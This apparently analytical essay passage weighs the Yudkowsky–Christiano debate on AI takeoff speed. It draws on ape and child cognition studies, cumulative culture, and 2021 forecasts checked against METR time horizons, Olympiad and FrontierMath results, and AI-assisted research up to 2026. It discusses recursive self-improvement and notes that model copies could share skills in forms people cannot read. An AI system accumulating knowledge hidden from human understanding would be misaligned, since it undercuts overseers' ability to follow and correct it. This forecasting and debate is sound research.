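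In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), de Waal, Boesch and Horner objected that the apes had to learn from another species. The children had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone behind a barrier. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences also applied to the physical tasks, on which the chimpanzees had done about as well as the children. They also said that the apes had been bolder than the children around unfamiliar people and objects, and that the only study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. This answers most of the objections well, but a single study can't rule out that human testers put the apes at a disadvantage.

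The ages matter more for the AI debate. The average chimpanzee in the experiment was ten years old, so a tie with toddlers is weak evidence of how adults of the two species compare. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes did equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes had stayed at the two-year-old level. The children already led on social tasks at two, and that lead grew. They may have pulled ahead because people taught them, or because their brains kept developing in ways that apes' brains don't, but separating the two explanations would require raising children without culture.

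The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and five baboons. The monkeys scored much like the great apes, despite having far smaller brains. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either monkeys, ravens and apes are about equally clever, or the tasks miss much of what makes some animals cleverer than others. If the tasks miss it, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that individual human minds are little better than those of chimpanzees.

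### Chimpanzees are not at zero

The one-time reading is most persuasive if chimpanzees accumulate no culture, because humans would then have gone from no accumulated culture to some. Some researchers believe that apes work out each skill for themselves, even when seeing others encourages them to try. If so, no ape could acquire a skill too hard for it to invent.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a box, an animal had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill after watching it. It was still hard to learn, and one chimpanzee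 saw 406 successes without ever succeeding herself.

Even insects can do something similar. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues left colonies with a two-step puzzle box for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened it. When they paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators, five learned to open it. So humans aren't the only animals that can learn from others what they failed to invent themselves. But in both experiments people designed the task and trained the first animals to solve it, so neither shows animals building up a culture unaided.

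Evidence from the wild is less direct. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) compares foraging methods with genetic links between chimpanzee groups. It uses data from 35 sites, according to the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. Some chimpanzees in the Congo region dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick, then fish for the termites with a frayed plant stem. Groups that used such tool sets had especially strong genetic links, even when they now lived far apart. Chimpanzees probably invented these tool sets rarely, and females spread their use when they moved to new groups. The genetic links show that the groups had contact, but not who learned what from whom.

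*The growing methodological toolkit* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas. At first they didn't migrate, but over several generations they travelled further and got better at finding high pastures. Researchers still disagree about whether such cases count as cumulative culture, and *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* calls the evidence from animals limited, circumstantial and contested.

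Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that animals also accumulate culture and copy accurately, so neither ability can explain human dominance. They propose that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, animal cultures affect a few activities such as feeding and courtship, while human culture keeps spreading into new ones.

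If chimpanzees accumulate a little culture, humans didn't start from zero, but there could still be a threshold above which knowledge keeps growing. Suppose that each generation of a species adds 0.9 per cent to its knowledge and loses 1 per cent. Its knowledge shrinks until only what individuals can easily reinvent is left. If each generation adds 1.1 per cent instead, the species' knowledge doubles about every 690 generations and keeps growing. A small improvement in brains, or more contact between groups, could move a species from the first case to the second.

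A species can cross that threshold only once, but it can still gain a great deal afterwards. If it added 1.1 per cent to its knowledge each generation and lost nothing, its knowledge would double every 63 generations, eleven times as fast. These numbers are invented to illustrate the point.

### Tallinn's puzzle

In a comment on the 2021 dialogues, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, wrote that humans seem to have become general reasoners at about the same time as they became able to support cultural evolution. He thought this coincidence was a difficulty for both sides and needed an explanation. Yudkowsky seemed to consider general reasoning far more important of the two, and Tallinn saw some support for this in how much individual scientists and inventors have achieved.

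Another commenter, following the physicist David Deutsch, suggested that the two abilities are one, because copying someone requires working out what that person is trying to achieve, which takes the same kind of thinking as solving a new problem. Someone else thought the abilities were separate but helped each other evolve. On this view, a mind that can consider more possibilities needs more information to choose between them, so it gains more from being told things. Reasoning is also more useful to an animal that can draw on what others have seen.

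There is a little evidence that social and individual learning evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. We would expect this if selection for learning from others also improves learning alone, but two species can differ for many other reasons.

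The coincidence may also be partly an illusion. Almost all the evidence of general reasoning in early humans consists of tools, art and other products of their culture. If general reasoning had appeared long before culture began to accumulate, it would have left few traces, and the two would still look simultaneous.

If Deutsch is right, asking how much of the human lead came from culture and how much from individual minds is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Henrich's feedback loop raises a similar difficulty, because in his account culture made individual brains better. Experiments on toddlers can't separate causes that strengthened each other as they evolved. Developers can separate them more easily in AI, by giving one system more text and another a better way of learning from the same text.

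### Copies that share everything

People who credit culture can still disagree about what to expect from AI. They may conclude that AI has already received the gain that made humans powerful and so won't repeat our leap, or that the power comes from accumulating knowledge, which AIs could do far better. Each person has to learn from scratch, but if developers could add what one copy of an AI learned to all the others, the others wouldn't have to learn it themselves.

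These conclusions are compatible because one concerns an AI's stock of knowledge and the other concerns how fast that stock grows. Training on human text gives an AI a large stock, which it can receive only once. Sharing between copies would affect the growth afterwards. Pope's argument that AI training has no genetic bottleneck is mainly about the stock and how efficiently AIs acquire it, so it is less reassuring about the growth rate.

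It is uncertain how much faster copies of an AI could accumulate knowledge. Libraries already lose very little, so AIs can't gain much by remembering what people have written down. They could gain more by copying skills that people find hard to explain, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to try. But identical copies may have identical ideas, in which case a million of them would contribute far less than a million different people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that knowledge accumulates more readily in laboratory groups that can use teaching or language, and in groups that are large or only partly connected. The result for partly connected groups suggests that sharing everything at once isn't always best, perhaps because everyone settles on the same solution too early. Developers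 could deal with this by letting teams of copies work separately for a while.

Who else can use what the copies learn also matters. Hanson expected useful discoveries to leak between projects, which would stop any one project from getting far ahead. But copies of one model could exchange skills in a form that neither people nor rival models could use. People and rival models would then be in a position more like that of chimpanzees, which gained nothing from human culture because they couldn't understand it.

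Crediting individual minds leaves the forecast just as open, because developers might improve AI's reasoning in one leap or a little at a time.

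## Did usefulness rise smoothly on the way to human level?

Whether humans owe their lead to bigger brains, better algorithms or culture, the hominin record suggests that AI would remain about as useful in an office as a chimpanzee for a long time, and then a modest improvement would make it enormously capable. Christiano instead expected AI to become useful early and improve steadily. By December 2026, AI's record was long enough to check many of both sides' forecasts.

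### Useful while still unreliable

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about why GPT-3 had so few uses. Yudkowsky thought the model was not quite right and not quite complete, like a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations on the road and is therefore almost worthless. Christiano thought it was still dumb. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and a large speed-up in programming well before any takeoff.

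Christiano was right, since coding assistants became popular while they still made plenty of mistakes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a standard programming test. People still found AI useful, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the share using it almost daily had more than doubled.

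Ngo had explained in 2021 why this might happen. People can do the tasks an AI can't, so an incomplete AI is still useful. Early hominins had no such partners, and Ngo thought they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been there to teach them. This difference between AI and hominins doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for.

Christiano's numbers were too low, however. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. At that rate, it would have earned at most about $320 million a year by 2026, when AI coding tools were earning billions. Yudkowsky had said that he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so the technology's success isn't evidence for or against his view.

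### From village idiot to Einstein

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge AI because they think of the "village idiot" and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. He thought the two were almost at the same point on a scale that includes all possible minds. An AI improving at a steady pace would therefore seem stupid for a long time and then pass through the human range very quickly.

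In 2021, Ngo used Yudkowsky's claim that the human range is narrow to argue against him. If the range is so narrow, it would be a strange coincidence for the limits of shallow AI to fall inside it. Ngo expected AI to do science better than the least able people before it became generally intelligent, so it should soon outdo the best scientists too. Yudkowsky replied that the range was a little wider than he used to think, since DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. But he suspected that AI without much general intelligence would never reach even the village idiot's level in science, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

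Yudkowsky's view has not held up well. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved since 1859. Yudkowsky could say that today's AI has the general intelligence that GPT-3 lacked, but in that case it arrived over several years of commercial releases, without the leap he expected. If today's AI still lacks general intelligence, shallow learning has gone far beyond the limit he suggested.

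AI has also taken years to cross the human range. ChatGPT could hold a conversation in 2022, and four years later AI was still worse than people at some kinds of research. Critics including David Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, have pointed out that no field has seen a takeoff as fast as Yudkowsky's picture implied. Critics also reject his inference from brains to abilities, because people's abilities vary enormously even though their brains are very similar.

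Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his main point was how far intelligence can rise above Einstein's, and the record so far doesn't contradict that. The human range may well be narrow compared with everything below it, since the four years AI took to cross it are only about 6 per cent of the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s. But four years was long enough for companies to release many generations of products, so a narrow range doesn't imply a sudden takeoff.

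### The Olympiad forecasts

The clearest forecast that Christiano and Yudkowsky both made was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted by Christiano in early 2022, records their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

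In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Google DeepMind reached the same standard. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true.

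Yudkowsky therefore won, but both men had thought the result unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so it should double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano's view by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and less on the slow growth of models. He gave AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problems, and said he would change his mind somewhat less if it won gold without solving them. Neither company's system solved the sixth and hardest problem in 2025. By his own rule, he should now put the probability of a hard takeoff clearly above his 2022 figure of 30 per cent,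 though perhaps a little below 50.

The result has little bearing on the comparison with chimpanzees. Christiano noted in advance that the question barely tested whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proofs and there was almost no trend to extend. When the result came in, one commenter admitted losing track of the theories behind the disagreement. AI's progress in the contest was also fairly gradual. OpenAI's early 2022 system had solved two Olympiad problems, Google DeepMind's reached the silver standard in 2024, and gold came a year later.

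### Looking for kinks

Shulman had said that "huge kinks" in AI progress in programming or difficult mathematics would support Yudkowsky's view, if they came from one local discovery rather than from more spending. The longest record for programming comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

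| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The o3 and GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and the Astra figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR changed its task set in 2026, so the later rows aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

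The length of task that AI can complete has grown faster since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. Faisal puts the latest figure at 3.6 months. These doubling times mean growth of about 3.6-fold a year over the whole series, sevenfold since 2023 and tenfold at the latest rate. Each year since 2023 has therefore brought about 18 months of progress at the long-run rate, and each year at the latest rate would bring almost 22. When AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in other technologies, it counted only advances worth at least ten years of earlier progress at once, and AI programming has had no jump close to that size on this measure.

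Part of the apparent speed-up in AI time horizons may come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. The scale can't explain the growth since then, because every model from o3 onwards is above that range.

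ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the shape of the curve, including any kinks. The shape could change, though, if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should.

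People who forecast AI progress by extending trends have mostly predicted too little of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of time horizons at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and Astra's time horizon of a working week is close to the 80th percentile. An error of this size shows that trends can steepen, but it is much closer to Christiano's picture of smooth progress than to a leap from chimpanzee to human.

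Progress in mathematics looks far more sudden. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI. When its top level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Steady improvement can produce a rise like this, because test scores can't go below zero or above 100 per cent. A score of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19 of solving a problem, and 97.6 per cent means odds of about 41 to 1. The odds rose about 770-fold in 14 months, or about 61 per cent a month. If they had grown at that constant rate, the score would have been 18 per cent after three months, 48 per cent after six and 79 per cent after nine. The first and last scores alone don't show whether the real improvement was steady or sudden.

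One way around this problem is to combine many tests, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, so progress may have sped up again in late 2026. But Shulman's test also requires a single discovery to be the cause, and computing power was also growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

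The best candidate for a break from smooth progress is still the change in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. It was plausibly worth more than a fourfold increase in computing, which was the test Christiano set himself in 2021 for a single clever idea. But rival companies copied it within months, and the gains came over several generations of models. It was a large improvement to a familiar kind of AI, and Christiano's view allows for a few of those.

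### AI's share of AI research

Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research and only later far outpace its human colleagues. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the estimate is right, Anthropic has reached the middle stage Christiano described, with human researchers still at work.

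Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

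Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, help from AI may be keeping the index rising at its old rate. Yudkowsky's hominin curve had the same ambiguity, since brains could have improved steadily despite falling returns if selection was getting stronger. The index is better evidence about the speed of progress than an executive's remark, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from AI.

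None of this yet tests how fast the final stage will be. If research speed doubles, it could then accelerate rapidly or soon level off, depending on r, which measures how quickly research effort turns into better software.

### Four years and 19 per cent

Christiano's best-known forecast was that world output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world output growth of 3.2 per cent in 2025 and 3.1 per cent in 2026. At that pace output doubles in about 22 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year.

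The forecast has therefore neither succeeded nor failed, and ordinary growth in 2026 is not strong evidence against it. If the growth rate itself rose by 70 per cent a year, it would go from 3.2 to 19 per cent in less than three and a half years.

Yudkowsky can claim a little support here. In their 2021 conversation, Shulman and Yudkowsky agreed that AI companies would probably buy enormous numbers of chips. Yudkowsky added that this could easily happen in a world that stayed "economically sad". So far he has been right about both. AI can do a week's worth of programming by itself, but growth in world output looks much as it did when AI could do two seconds' worth. Christiano might reply that most of this ability is less than two years old and that businesses take time to change.

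Christiano chose the test's four-year threshold so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in economic history. AI Impacts then found two periods, around the spread of farming, when output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had probably been wrong about the history, though he distrusted the ancient figures. If those figures are right, growth around the spread of farming was more sudden than his definition of a slow takeoff allows.

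### The last step from *Homo erectus*

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach ours. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he called the paper's opening version of the evolutionary argument for this view "incredibly oversimplified", but he thought a more careful analysis led to roughly the same conclusion.

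His later remarks help to date the first step. In 2021 he said that GPT-3 lacked a chimpanzee's depth and could never have invented the hand-axe. By that judgement, AI had not reached the level of *Homo erectus* after about 65 years of research. If it is now close to human level, the last step took at most five years, which fits his expectation that it would be very short.

The result looks different if we measure effort instead of years. Suppose AI computing capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year throughout those five years, as additions to it have since 2024. About 99 per cent of all the capacity ever built would then date from those five years. The last step would have taken by far the most capacity, whereas in evolution it took a tiny part of the total time. Christiano, too, would have expected a short last step, because spending in the field was growing so fast. The forecast has held in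 the form Yudkowsky gave it, but it does little to support his reading of the fossils.

### Smaller forecasts from 2021

Several other signs that the participants named in 2021 are now easier to judge. Yudkowsky reasoned that if Christiano was right, someone should be willing to spend about $120 million on GPT-4, ten times the cost of GPT-3. He also said he would not be very surprised if GPT-4's test scores stayed on trend but it seemed hardly any smarter in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to improve along with the scores.

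| Sign or forecast | What happened | Whose view gains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spends about $120 million to train GPT-4 | OpenAI's chief executive said it cost more than $100 million | Christiano's |
| GPT-4's scores rise, but people hardly notice | people found it much smarter than GPT-3 | Shulman's and Christiano's |
| Ordinary good programmers earn $20 million a year | no | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
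| A developer spends over $50 billion to train one model | no | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
| World output grows by 10 per cent in a year because of AI | no | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before it speeds up the economy much | yes, in November 2026 | Yudkowsky's, slightly |

The last four rows support Yudkowsky's view only slightly, because Christiano hadn't said that the first three of these would happen by 2026, and the proof came from a field where AI had been improving for years. Christiano better predicted how AI would develop, while Yudkowsky better predicted how little the economy would change.

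### Room for a later leap

Yudkowsky allowed that AI could be useful before the leap. In September 2021 Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if, ten years later, AI was a pretty big deal but nothing more dramatic had happened. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. He imagined that people would have built many neat things in areas where an AI could practise against itself or learn from huge collections of data. He wrote that other kinds of AI might come before humanlike AI and be around for a few years, but humanlike AI would be no less possible.

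METR's latest results fit this description fairly well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations. Newsroom America reports that the models did best where software can check the answer, as in programming. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own data.

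Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can say that judgement is what chimpanzees lack and AI still has to acquire, so all progress since GPT-3 has belonged to the shallow stage and its smoothness is no evidence about what comes next. Someone who agrees with Christiano can answer that judgement is just harder to train, because nobody can check it automatically, and that it will improve gradually as other abilities did.

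The smooth years should still move people somewhat towards Christiano's view. If he gave each year a 90 per cent chance of being smooth and Yudkowsky gave it 70 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, five smooth years multiply the odds in Christiano's favour by about 3.5. The Olympiad result then cuts that to about 1.8. That modest lead depends on counting 2024 and 2026 as smooth.

The zero for useful test designs is weak evidence of a missing ability. A threshold would produce it, but so would a task that is still slightly too hard. AI did almost as badly on FrontierMath's top level in July 2025, and 14 months later it could solve nearly all of it.
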